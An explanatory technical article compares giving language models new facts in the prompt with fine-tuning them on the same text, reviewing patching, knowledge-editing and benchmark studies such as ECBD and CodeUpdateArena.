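# New knowledge in the prompt versus new knowledge in the weights: what the difference shows about where a language model stores it

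## Two ways to give a model new information, and what a gap between them can show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so information about later events, or information too private or obscure to appear in the training text, has to reach the model some other way.

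There are two common ways to give a language model new information. In prepending, an engineer places a text containing the information in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the weights unchanged. A chatbot relies on this when it searches the web and answers from the pages it found. In fine-tuning, the engineer trains the finished model a little further on the same text, which changes the weights. Prepending takes up space in every prompt, and its effect ends with the prompt. Fine-tuning aims to give the model parametric knowledge, which is encoded in its weights and can be used without any mention in the prompt.

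Models often answer a question correctly when the relevant text is in the prompt but fail after training on the same text. Researchers first measured this gap with definitions of new entities. Others have since found it with changed programming functions and invented news, and some have closed or even reversed it. The gap makes it harder to keep a model up to date. It is also evidence about how a model stores what it learns, but it needs careful interpretation because a failure after fine-tuning can have several quite different causes.

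### One invented fact, two routes

Suppose someone makes up the sentence "Tamsin Orrell is a citizen of Portugal", using a name that doesn't appear in a model's training text. In the prompt route, the prompt contains this sentence followed by the question "Which country is Tamsin Orrell a citizen of?"

The model splits the input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, layer *l* updates the hidden state of token *i* by addition:

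$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* is the output of attention, the only operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention scores the relevance of that token and all earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their hidden states, weighted by the scores. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own way of scoring. The term *m* is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's state separately. Because both terms are added to the old state, higher layers can still use what a lower layer contributed.

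By the time the model has to answer, the word "Portugal" in the first sentence has its own hidden states, and the tokens at the end of the prompt can attend to them. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested whether the answer comes from hidden states like these, using two small Qwen models. One prompt stated that the user's dog is called Pepper and then asked for the dog's name. A second prompt had the same layout with Rocky in place of Pepper. Jumle then used activation patching, copying hidden states from the Pepper run into the Rocky run, one location at a time, and measuring how far the model's preference moved from Rocky to Pepper.

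Copying the state at the word "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer. Copying the state at the name swung the preference completely, until the last layers. On one of the two models, Jumle also blocked the answer position from attending to the name. This removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered the last five layers; the rest of the information travelled through tokens in between. The experiment used seven facts, and the interval around the 59% runs from 41% to 81%, but the results are clear enough to conclude that the model reads a prompt fact in its late layers, from the place where the prompt stated it.

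Jumle also argues that attention computes what is needed from the prompt anew for each question, which would explain why a model can use one sentence in a prompt to answer an open question, answer a yes-or-no question or write a birthday message. None of this carries over to the next conversation, which starts from the same weights.

In the training route the sentence about Tamsin Orrell is training data. The usual objective is next-token loss. For a text *d* made of tokens *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, it is

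$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and the probability is the one the model gives to each token after seeing the tokens before it. After "Tamsin Orrell is a citizen of", the untrained model gives "Portugal" a low probability, so the loss is high. The training algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this until the model completes the sentence reliably. Then the tester removes the sentence and asks the question alone. There is now no "Portugal" in the prompt to attend to. The answer has to come from what the changed weights do to the hidden states of the question.

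When the new text is prepended to the question, the model processes both together. Training on the text changes the weights before the model sees the question, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text's exact words.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to some of the weight matrices. In the simplest form, which Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, use, the add-on to a matrix *W* is the product of two vectors *b* and *a*. Where the matrix used to turn an input *o* into *Wo*, it now gives

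$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,o = Wo + \langle a, o\rangle\, b$$

Here ⟨*a*, *o*⟩ is a number that measures how strongly the input *o* points along *a*. The add-on therefore contributes a fixed direction, *b*, scaled by this number. Practical adapters have several trained pairs of *a* and *b* for each matrix.

### The gap, and what prepending controls for

The gap is accuracy with the text in the prompt minus accuracy after fine-tuning on the same text and testing without it:

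$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}\big[p_\theta(y \mid d, x)\big] - \mathrm{Acc}\big[p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, *d* is the text containing the new information, *x* is a question about it and *y* is an answer. θ is the original weights, and θ′ is the weights after training on *d*. So *p*_θ(*y* | *d*, *x*) is the probability that the original model gives to *y* when it reads the text and then the question, and *p*_θ′(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the retrained model gives to *y* when it reads only the question. Acc converts these probabilities into a score, the share of test questions for which the model's preferred answer is correct. In programming tasks, the score is usually the share of generated programs that pass their tests. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the texts in the prompt and 35 after training on them, the gap is 55 percentage points.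 A negative gap means the model scored higher after training than with the texts in the prompt.

Prepending controls for two uninteresting reasons why a fine-tuned model might fail. The text might not contain enough information to answer the question, or the question might require reasoning that the model cannot do. If the same model answers correctly with the text in its prompt, neither reason applies, and the problem must lie in the step from text to weights or the step from weights to answer. The second reason matters most for questions that need more than recall, such as two-hop questions, which chain two facts together. For example, what is the capital of the country that Tamsin Orrell is a citizen of? The invented sentence supplies the first fact, that Orrell is a citizen of Portugal, and the model already knows the second, that Portugal's capital is Lisbon. Portugal, which the question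 does not name, is the bridge entity. If the model answers "Lisbon" with the sentence in the prompt, it can chain the two facts.

A careful experiment also needs the original model's score on the question alone, Acc[*p*_θ(*y* | *x*)], to distinguish learning from prior knowledge or lucky guessing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) show in *Memory vs. Context?* how leaving out this score can mislead. They gave 31 models prompts that contradicted well-known facts, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London, and recorded whether each model answered from the prompt or from memory. Several small models almost never gave the remembered author of a book. Those models also scored zero on book authors when the prompt contained no contradicting statement, so they had no stored author to give, and their results aren't evidence of a strong readiness to follow the prompt.

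The same experiments suggest that prompt accuracy is not a fixed ceiling. Even when the prompt contradicted what the models had memorised about world capitals, they gave the memorised answer about 30% of the time on average, and in one model the phrasing of the question alone changed that rate by 95 percentage points. A text that overrides an old fact has to compete with a memorised answer, unlike a text about an invented person. The gap between prompt and weights can therefore look smaller for overridden facts only because prompt accuracy is lower.

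### Four explanations of a gap

The possible causes differ in what they predict for other tests on the same fine-tuned model.

| Explanation | Result on the training sentence itself | What else points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was never written into the weights | Fails | No request form works, and patching hidden states brings nothing back |
| It was written, but answers only to wordings close to the training text | Succeeds | Questions that ask for the same fact in another form fail |
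| It was written, but does not reach the computation that must use it | Succeeds | Direct questions work in several forms, while two-hop questions fail until patching moves the information |
| The comparison is unequal | Either | The gap shrinks with a better training recipe, or when the prompt stops singling out the right passage |

A request form is the wording in which someone asks for a fact, such as a sentence to complete, a list entry or a question. If a model fails in one form, training may still have written something to its weights. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model to another, is a more direct check. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states between layers at successive stages of fine-tuning. In the cases they traced, this rarely helped before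 the model had memorised the facts, but did help afterwards. A null result from patching is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the experimenter may have copied the wrong state.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of experiments on small models trained from scratch, gives the clearest early example of models that can recall a fact only when prompted with some wordings. The models were trained on biographies of up to 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of them. While training on the biographies, they predicted the first token of each biographical detail with more than 99% accuracy. But they scored close to zero on questions about the other half of the people, even when each person had appeared 1,350 times in training. Adding varied rewritings of the biographies to the original training text raised the score.

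*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) later proved, for a much simplified model, that question training need not revisit every stored fact, but must cover enough of the sentence patterns in which the facts first appeared. With too little coverage, the facts stay in the weights but questions can't retrieve them. The LoRA equation illustrates the same point. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on editing single facts, separates the problem of what to add to the hidden state (the write) from the problem of which hidden states to add it to (the address). In the equation, *b* is the write and *a* is the address. If *a* matches only the hidden states that the training sentence produces, a reworded question will have a small ⟨*a*, *o*⟩, so almost none of *b* will be added.

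In large models under ordinary training too, retrieving a fact can depend on how the request is worded. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 well-known facts through 105 published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They asked for each fact in six forms, including an open question, a blank to fill, a multiple-choice item and a statement to verify. If all forms drew on a single shared store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one form and was generally competent at a second should also retrieve the fact in the second. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, the model did not do so when expected. The rate depends on how strictly one defines retrieval; for a larger OLMo model it ranged from 33.5% to about half. The researchers also found small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons tied to one fact in one form. In a representative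 test, disabling such a set cut accuracy in that form by 29% to 89%, and accuracy on the same fact in other forms by at most 8%.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact inert if a model can answer direct questions about it but can't generalise from it, and active if it can do both. To measure the difference, they taught models arbitrary labels that followed a known relation, without stating the relation. For example, all European places got the label "crab" and all Asian places "zebra". The models learned the labels for some places and then had to label others. A model that can build on its knowledge of continents should label Munich correctly after learning about Paris. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how well a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the subject's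 hidden state before training. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model, and it stayed at 0.70 or above after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation and for other factors. These are correlations, and learning a new label is a different task from answering a two-hop question, but the results do show that a model can recall facts well without being able to generalise from them.

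In practice, a wording problem is hard to tell from a problem of reach, because a two-hop question is also worded very differently from the training text. If the model answers direct questions about the same fact in many forms but still fails the two-hop question, the problem is one of reach.

The most mundane explanation for a gap is that the comparison is unequal, which is easy to overlook. The prompt supplies exactly the right passage, and the presence of a passage is itself a cue to answer from it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement by Cheng and colleagues, in which a model given a passage before a question it could answer from memory abandoned its trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. The fine-tuned model gets the question without that cue. A harder test of the prompt route would place the right passage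 among many others.

A weak training recipe may also widen the gap. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used LoRA to teach a set of synthetic facts to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used the same examples each time and changed only which layers they trained. The model scored 89.6% on direct and reworded questions with adapters in all layers, 32.4% with adapters in an early quarter of the layers, and 52.1% with adapters in a late quarter. Training only the early layers would therefore have made the gap between prompt and weights 57 points wider than training all of them. All-layer training has more parameters, though the broad pattern largely held when the researchers equalised the count. All-layer training also did worse on specificity, which is how far an update leaves the model's other knowledge and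 abilities unchanged. The late-layer adapter was 24 points better than the all-layer one at withholding the new fact where it did not apply.

### Two stores inside one model

There is direct evidence that models use different components to answer from the prompt and from their weights. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how three models of three to eight billion parameters answer questions with words taken from a given passage. They looked for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that account for a behaviour. In one set of prompts, the passage gave a plausible false answer, such as New York as the site of Seattle's Space Needle, and the models answered from the passage. In the other set, a dash stood in place of the answer, and the models answered from memory. The researchers then replaced the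 activity of components with its value from a run on a scrambled prompt, and measured how much this damaged the answer.

Replacing about ten attention heads was enough to ruin answers from the passage, while ruining answers from memory took more than thirty. MLPs mattered for answering from memory in all three models, but in two of them they mattered little for answering from the passage. The two circuits shared few components. Strengthening attention to the passage's answer in the relevant layers made the model give that answer to 92% of the questions it had been answering from memory. Disabling the main memory MLPs did the same for 68%.

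The memory circuit comes from an unusual stimulus, a passage with a dash in it, which may account for some of the difference. Fouilhé and colleagues also report Li and colleagues' finding that individual heads can swap between the two roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. So the division of labour probably holds better for the network as a whole than for any particular head. Even so, a gap should not be surprising, because a model's skill at reading a passage is little evidence of whether training has stored the same fact where the recall mechanism can retrieve it.

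Where that machinery sits depends on the model. Much of the evidence comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, so that the model loses the fact, and then restores hidden states or module outputs from a clean run, one place at a time. If restoring a place brings the answer back, that place carries the fact. Choe and colleagues ran this and related tests on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models the early MLP layers stood out, in line with the original work on GPT models. In Qwen models and one LLaMA model, the early attention layers also stood out, sometimes more than the MLP layers. The tests did not fully agree. In one Qwen model, severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the effect by only 8%, while severing the equivalent MLP layer reduced it by 84%. A blunter test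 that zeroed the attention outputs did show that they matter. Evidence about which layers hold a fact in one model family therefore only suggests a hypothesis about other families.

Knowing where a model recalls a fact does not necessarily show where to change it, which matters for anyone hoping to repair a gap by training particular layers. ROME, the best-known method for editing single facts, rewrites one MLP weight matrix in a layer that its inventors chose using causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that reasoning on 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew, comparing the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there for each fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone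 explained 1.6%. At ROME's default layer, its correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

A common way to confirm that a component holds a behaviour is to edit it and see whether the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch later challenged this inference, working on truthfulness rather than single facts. They trained optimal edits for 16 of 1,024 attention heads, chosen because earlier work had identified them as responsible for truthful answers, and the edits did about as well as training all the heads. But edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own.

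*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words in any order, alongside left-to-right models of matching size. Tracing and direct tests of edit success both pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. This result is compatible with the objection from Hase and colleagues, who accept that tracing helped to identify that region but argue that tracing a particular fact does not predict the best layer for editing it.

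Fine-tuning is usually less targeted than ROME and changes every layer that isn't frozen. If patching finds "Portugal" in the hidden state of "Orrell" at layer 20 of a fine-tuned model, the information has reached that point and later layers could use it. But the weights that put it there may be many layers lower, and the easiest layers to train the next fact into may be different again.

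## Definitions of new entities: the first measurements

In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared new knowledge in the prompt with new knowledge in the weights. Several later studies repeated the comparison, including one by members of the same group on programming functions. The 2023 team chose things that appeared after a model's training text ended, such as a new television series or a wildfire. They gave the model a one-sentence definition of each and tested how well it predicted missing words in other sentences about it. For example, someone who reads that *Dracula* is a drama horror television serial can guess that it makes viewers feel scared, although the definition doesn't contain that word.

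Earlier studies of model editing had mostly checked whether a model could repeat an inserted fact when given a paraphrased request. In those tests the answer was part of the training text. Onoe and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could also draw inferences from a new fact, which they call propagation. In the gap formula, *d* is the definition, *x* is a sentence with something missing, and *y* is the missing part.

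### Three test sets and a score

The main test set is ECBD, from *Entity Cloze By Date* by Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022). They dated each entity using Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article as the definition. The test sentences come from later in the same article. In each one, they hid a noun phrase or a random run of up to five words, starting no more than ten words after the entity's name.

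The 2023 study used 1,000 of these sentences about 208 entities that originated between January 2020 and September 2021. Some would be hard for a person to complete too. For example, knowing that Cravity is a South Korean boy band formed by Starship Entertainment doesn't help much in guessing that its New Artist Award was "their first award" since its debut.

ECBD-easy contains 152 sentences whose hidden words appear in the definition. For example, the definition of the Mangum Fire places it in Arizona, and "Arizona" is also the hidden word in a sentence about where the fire spread. The third set, Entity Inferences, has 170 handwritten sentences about 85 entities, which are television shows, natural disasters and invented people. Each sentence has about ten possible answers. Some sentences can be completed with a fact stated in the definition, such as a show's genre. Others need a little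 common sense, such as knowing that people watch shows. The definition contains the answer for 92 of the 170 sentences, but for only 29 of the 1,000 ECBD sentences.

Entity Inferences uses accuracy. The two ECBD sets have no list of options, so the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unexpected the correct words are to the model. For an answer of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

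A model that is certain of every correct token has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives each correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. Because models split text into tokens differently, perplexities can only be compared within one model.

The hidden words depend on the entity. When Onoe and colleagues replaced the names of well-known entities with "the entity" in their 2022 tests, the median perplexity of the hidden words rose by 32.2%.

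### What happened to the scores

The researchers tested GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), which read from left to right, and T5-large (770 million), which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For each definition, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that one sentence. They also tried two editing methods, MEND and ROME. MEND uses an auxiliary network, trained in advance, to turn fine-tuning's weight change into a more targeted one. ROME, the method from the localization studies that edits a single matrix, treats that matrix as a table linking subjects to facts.

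| Test set | Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on the definition | Definition in the prompt | Another entity's definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Inferences (accuracy, %) | GPT-Neo | 34.1 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 27.7 |
| | GPT2-XL | 32.9 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 26.5 |
| | T5-large | 42.9 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| ECBD (perplexity) | GPT-Neo | 38.8 | 36.8 | 22.5 | 55.1 |
| | GPT2-XL | 42.8 | 39.4 | 26.6 | 56.3 |
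| | T5-large | 17.0 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| ECBD-easy (perplexity) | GPT-Neo | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 35.7 |
| | GPT2-XL | 31.0 | 16.8 | 3.5 | 37.1 |
| | T5-large | 14.3 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

On Entity Inferences the gap is small, at 2.3 percentage points for GPT-Neo and 1.2 for GPT2-XL. But fine-tuning also reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy on similar sentences about other entities, the measure of specificity here, from 34.1% to 18.3%. Most likely, training on one definition made its words more probable whatever the question was about, which also casts some doubt on the gain from 34.1% to 57.7%.

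On ECBD, putting the definition in the prompt helped GPT-Neo much more than fine-tuning on it did. The results are easier to compare if perplexity is converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave each correct token. This was about 2.6% for the original model, 2.7% for the fine-tuned model, and 4.4% for the model with the definition in its prompt. On ECBD-easy, where the definition contains the answer, the figures were 4.7%, 8.3% and 31%. Fine-tuning helped there, but still much less than putting the definition in the prompt.

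The editing methods did no better. On GPT-Neo, MEND reached a perplexity of 12.6 on ECBD-easy, close to fine-tuning, but raised perplexity on ECBD to 48.6. On Entity Inferences with GPT2-XL, ROME scored 54.3%, below fine-tuning, though it did less harm to other entities. Its perplexities on ECBD were above 100. The researchers left those results out of their main comparison because ROME requires a subject, a relation and an object, and most definitions don't fit that form.

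The last column of the table is a control in which the prompt starts with the definition of a different entity. This raised perplexity on ECBD by 16.3 points for GPT-Neo and 13.5 points for GPT2-XL. The right definition therefore helps because of its content, not simply because a Wikipedia sentence signals what kind of text comes next.

With T5, by contrast, a random definition slightly improved the score on ECBD, and on ECBD-easy it helped exactly as much as the right one. Some of T5's gain from prepending the definition therefore does not come from information about the entity.

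### Words seen in training and inferences from them

Onoe and colleagues analyzed lexical overlap by splitting the GPT-Neo results according to whether the definition contained the answer. Fine-tuning improved predictions on average when it did, but barely changed them for most ECBD examples when it did not. Results on Entity Inferences looked slightly better, with some improvement even when the answer was absent from the definition.

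Training with next-token loss on the definition of the Mangum Fire directly raises the probability of "Arizona". Training on the definition of *Dracula* directly raises the probability of "horror" but not of "scared", which can become more likely only as a side effect. When the definition is in the prompt, the model can attend to "horror" and use what it already knows about horror and fear.

A model could therefore pass a test of newly learned facts just by becoming more likely to say certain words. Prepending the definition also helped most when it contained the answer, but it did more than enable copying. The definition contained the answer for only 29 of the 1,000 ECBD sentences, so repeating whole answers can explain little of the drop in perplexity from 38.8 to 22.5.

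Onoe and colleagues then tested whether a looser resemblance between the definition and the test sentence was enough for fine-tuning to help. They sorted the examples by how many words the two had in common. On Entity Inferences, examples with more shared words gained more from fine-tuning. On ECBD there was almost no correlation, which they take as a sign that the inferences there are different and harder.

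They also estimated an upper bound for fine-tuning by training GPT-Neo on the test sentence itself. On ECBD-easy, training on the definition came reasonably close to this bound. On ECBD it fell far short, and further passes over the definition made perplexity worse. So a handful of updates can teach the model a sentence, but on ECBD, training on the definition was a poor way to teach it to predict other sentences about the entity.

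### The four explanations

Fine-tuning clearly stored something from the definitions in GPT-Neo's weights. In a follow-up by the same group, *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) measured the model's perplexity on the definition itself. Fine-tuning brought this perplexity close to its minimum within five to ten updates, and the original ECBD experiments had used five updates at the same learning rate (the size of each step).

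The possibility is still open for T5. T5 learned by filling in random blanks in the definition, and Onoe and colleagues point out that the blanks might never have covered the answer. The learning rate on ECBD was also more than 160 times lower than on Entity Inferences, where T5 did improve. T5's perplexity did not change on ECBD or on unrelated sentences, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the model.

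A dependence on wording is consistent with the overlap results, but the follow-up study complicates that explanation. Padmanabhan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then reworded the request. The model preferred the false answer to the true one for 92% of the reworded prompts, so new wording was not a major obstacle. But on prompts about other subjects, such as the Louvre, it preferred the true answer only 10.5% of the time, down from 53.7% before training. Those prompts opened with the false statement, which makes the test harsher. A model that has become more likely to say "Rome" in response to almost any prompt will do well on paraphrases without having learned much about the Eiffel Tower.

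ECBD can't show whether a fact is stored but fails to reach the computation that needs it, because its sentences mix many kinds of inference and some have answers that nobody could infer from the definition. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) ran a later, cleaner experiment in *PropMEND*. They took RippleEdit, a set of changed facts and questions about their consequences, and sorted the questions by whether the inserted sentence contained the answer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the sentence raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answer was in the sentence, and lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. With the sentence in the prompt instead, accuracy was 36.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Fine-tuning therefore did much better than the prompt when the model could copy the answer, but worse when the model had to work it out.

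Many RippleEdit questions concern obscure people and places, so a model may fail because it lacks the other fact needed for the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote short stories linking invented people and companies to well-known entities. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the test asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with extra training on some of the background facts. It correctly answered 91.2% of the plain questions, such as what the currency of the United States is. With the story in the prompt, it correctly answered 63.1% of the two-hop questions, such as the one about Jacobson. After fine-tuning on the story it answered 12.0% correctly, against 8.0% with no story at all.

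The 51-point gap must therefore come from storage or retrieval. These scores can't distinguish the two, because they don't show whether the fine-tuned model could have named Jacobson's birthplace when asked directly.

The comparison may still have been unequal. Each of the 2023 results comes from a single run, and the training text for each entity was one sentence. Padmanabhan and colleagues added five sentences about each entity, written by GPT-3.5, to the training text. On Entity Inferences this took GPT-Neo to 66.5%, above the 60.0% it reached with the definition in the prompt. On a newer edition of ECBD, with entities from 2022, the extra sentences gave no benefit: perplexity was 28.9 after training with them, 28.5 after training on the definition alone, and 21.9 with the definition in the prompt. Training the model to match the predictions it made with the definition in its prompt worked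 better, lowering perplexity to 25.3.

*PropMEND* supports the same conclusion without using any extra text about the new fact. Like MEND, it passes the weight change from the inserted sentence through an auxiliary network. Liu and colleagues trained this network on thousands of other facts, rewarding it when the edited model could answer questions about their consequences. On the invented stories, the edited model scored 64.0%, level with prepending. With a smaller version of the network, the edited model scored 56.7% after this training, but only 10.6% when the network was rewarded for paraphrases instead, as in MEND. One short text can therefore be enough to support inference, provided the update is designed for it.

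The method was less successful on entities and relations that were absent from the network's own training, where it scored 17.7% and prepending scored 51.9%. The network must have learned, in part, which consequences people are likely to ask about.

Onoe and colleagues concluded that their models could learn to reproduce facts from a definition, but that drawing inferences from those facts was much harder. This holds for plain fine-tuning on a definition, but it is weaker as a claim about what weights can hold, because a different training objective achieved better results.

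The models are also very small by current standards. Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the ECBD test on LLaMA-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning made its perplexity slightly worse, from 8.6 to 9.0, and prepending improved it to 7.2. The difference may be narrower partly because the model's training text ran to August 2022, so some of the entities were not new to it. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), Li and Goyal trained two stronger models on documents describing simulated changes in the world. Even the best model trained in the ordinary way correctly answered fewer than 2% of the questions that required reasoning from the changes.

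## Changed programming functions: documentation in the prompt or in training

Definitions of new entities are an imperfect test of inference, because some of the missing words are impossible to work out from the definition. Computer code is easier to judge, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. The question also matters in practice, because the maintainers of libraries, the collections of ready-made functions that programmers build on, keep adding options, renaming arguments and removing functions. A model trained before such a change will keep writing calls to the old version.

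Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeUpdateArena* that training a model on the documentation of a changed function was not enough to make it write programs that use the change, although putting the same documentation in the prompt did help.

### An argument that NumPy does not have

NumPy is Python's main library for numerical arrays. Its function `argsort` returns the positions of an array's elements, ordered from the smallest element to the largest. For the scores 30, 10 and 20 it returns 1, 2, 0, because Python counts from 0 and the smallest score is at position 1. In one of the benchmark's updates, `argsort` gains an argument called `reverse`. With `reverse=True` it sorts in descending order and returns 0, 2, 1 for the same scores.

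The real `argsort` has no such argument. Liu and colleagues used invented updates because newer models would soon be trained on text about any real ones. For each update, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence description, a new signature (the line that lists a function's name and arguments), a docstring (the text that documents a function) and a reason for the change. It also wrote tests and a working version of the new function, usually a short wrapper around the old one. The researchers then removed duplicates and trivial changes by hand, along with every update that had fewer than three usable programming tasks. This left 161 updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages, with 670 tasks. Nearly half of the tasks concern the `math` and `numpy` packages.

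Each task describes a small real-world problem and gives the signature of the program to write. A task about `argsort` might ask for a program that ranks students from highest to lowest score. A model can solve that without the update by sorting in ascending order and reversing the result, so an ordinary pass rate would not show whether it had learned the update.

The benchmark's score, UPass, therefore counts a program only if it passes all the tests with the new version of the function installed and fails at least one with the old version. A program that calls `argsort(scores, reverse=True)` meets both conditions, because the old function does not accept the `reverse` argument. A program that sorts and then reverses passes with both versions, so it does not count.

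The model writes five programs for each task. If *c*ᵢ of the five programs for task *i* count as successes, the score over *D* tasks is

$$\mathrm{UPass@}k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[1 - \binom{5-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{5}{k}\right]$$

This is the average chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn from the five succeeds. For *k* = 1 it equals the share of programs that succeed, and for *k* = 5 it equals the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in five attempts.

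At first, many of the tests GPT-4 wrote called the new function to compute the expected result. With the old function installed, such a test fails whatever the program does, so even an ordinary program appeared to rely on the update. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, an open code model with seven billion parameters, scored 29.4% at UPass@5 without any information about the updates. After the researchers replaced these calls with fixed values in 4,114 of the 4,221 tests, its score fell to 6.4%.

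### Docstrings and worked examples

The comparison has four conditions. In the first, the model gets no information about the update. In the second, the prompt opens with the description, the new signature and the docstring. In the third, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on that same text for ten passes. In the fourth, they trained on worked examples instead: two tasks about the update with their solutions, each repeated, and two tasks about some other update. They then tested the model on a further task about the same update. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading commercial models of the time, only in the first two conditions.

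| Model (UPass@5, %) | No information | Docstring in the prompt | Trained on the docstring | Trained on worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 7.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 (6.7 billion) | 5.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7 billion) | 6.4 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 71.9 | – | – |

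Training on the docstring changed every score by less than one point. Putting the docstring in the prompt gave higher scores than training on it, by 15.1 points for DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 and 13.5 for v1. The difference was only 3.3 points for CodeLlama, because the docstring hardly helped that model even in the prompt.

Training on worked examples did much better than using the docstring, whether in the prompt or in training. This is not strictly a negative gap, because the training text was different from the docstring. Each example shows the new argument in a solution to a similar problem, while the docstrings contain no examples because GPT-4 was instructed to leave them out.

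The low scores in the prompt condition do not mean the smaller models were unable to solve the tasks. Liu and colleagues also counted every program that passed its tests with the new function installed, whether or not it used the update. By that count, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 64.3% of the tasks with no information about the update and 70.7% with the docstring in its prompt, but it used the update in only 22.1%. The prompt template mentions the update but contains no explicit instruction to use it, and the model evidently had another solution for most tasks.

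UPass therefore depends on both knowing about a change and using it when an older method would also work. By contrast, the example-trained model used the update in 47.2% of the tasks but solved slightly fewer tasks overall (61.3%) than the untouched model.

Training usually damaged the models' other abilities, as measured on 82 short programming exercises from HumanEval after 25 of the single updates. Before training, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 67.1% at the first attempt, compared with 56.4% after training on one docstring and 37.3% after training on worked examples of one update. CodeLlama fell from 39.8% to 28.8% after docstring training and 17.0% after example training. DeepSeek-Coder v1 lost nine percentage points after docstring training but gained three after example training, and the paper does not explain why the two DeepSeek models differ. Even a learning rate a thousand times smaller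 seriously harmed v1.5, while both models needed a rate above 0.0001 before example training beat documentation in the prompt.

### What training on unrelated updates achieved

The researchers then varied the mix of examples to find out which part of it mattered. They used one task for each of the 161 updates.

| Condition (UPass@5, %) | DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | DeepSeek-Coder v1 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 7.4 | 4.3 |
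| Docstring in the prompt | 21.7 | 18.6 |
| Trained on examples of three unrelated updates | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| Trained on examples of the tested update only | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Trained on the tested update plus one unrelated update | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The baseline of 7.4 for v1.5 is calculated from the differences reported with most of its scores. The published baseline is 4.3, the same as for v1, apparently because of a copying error.

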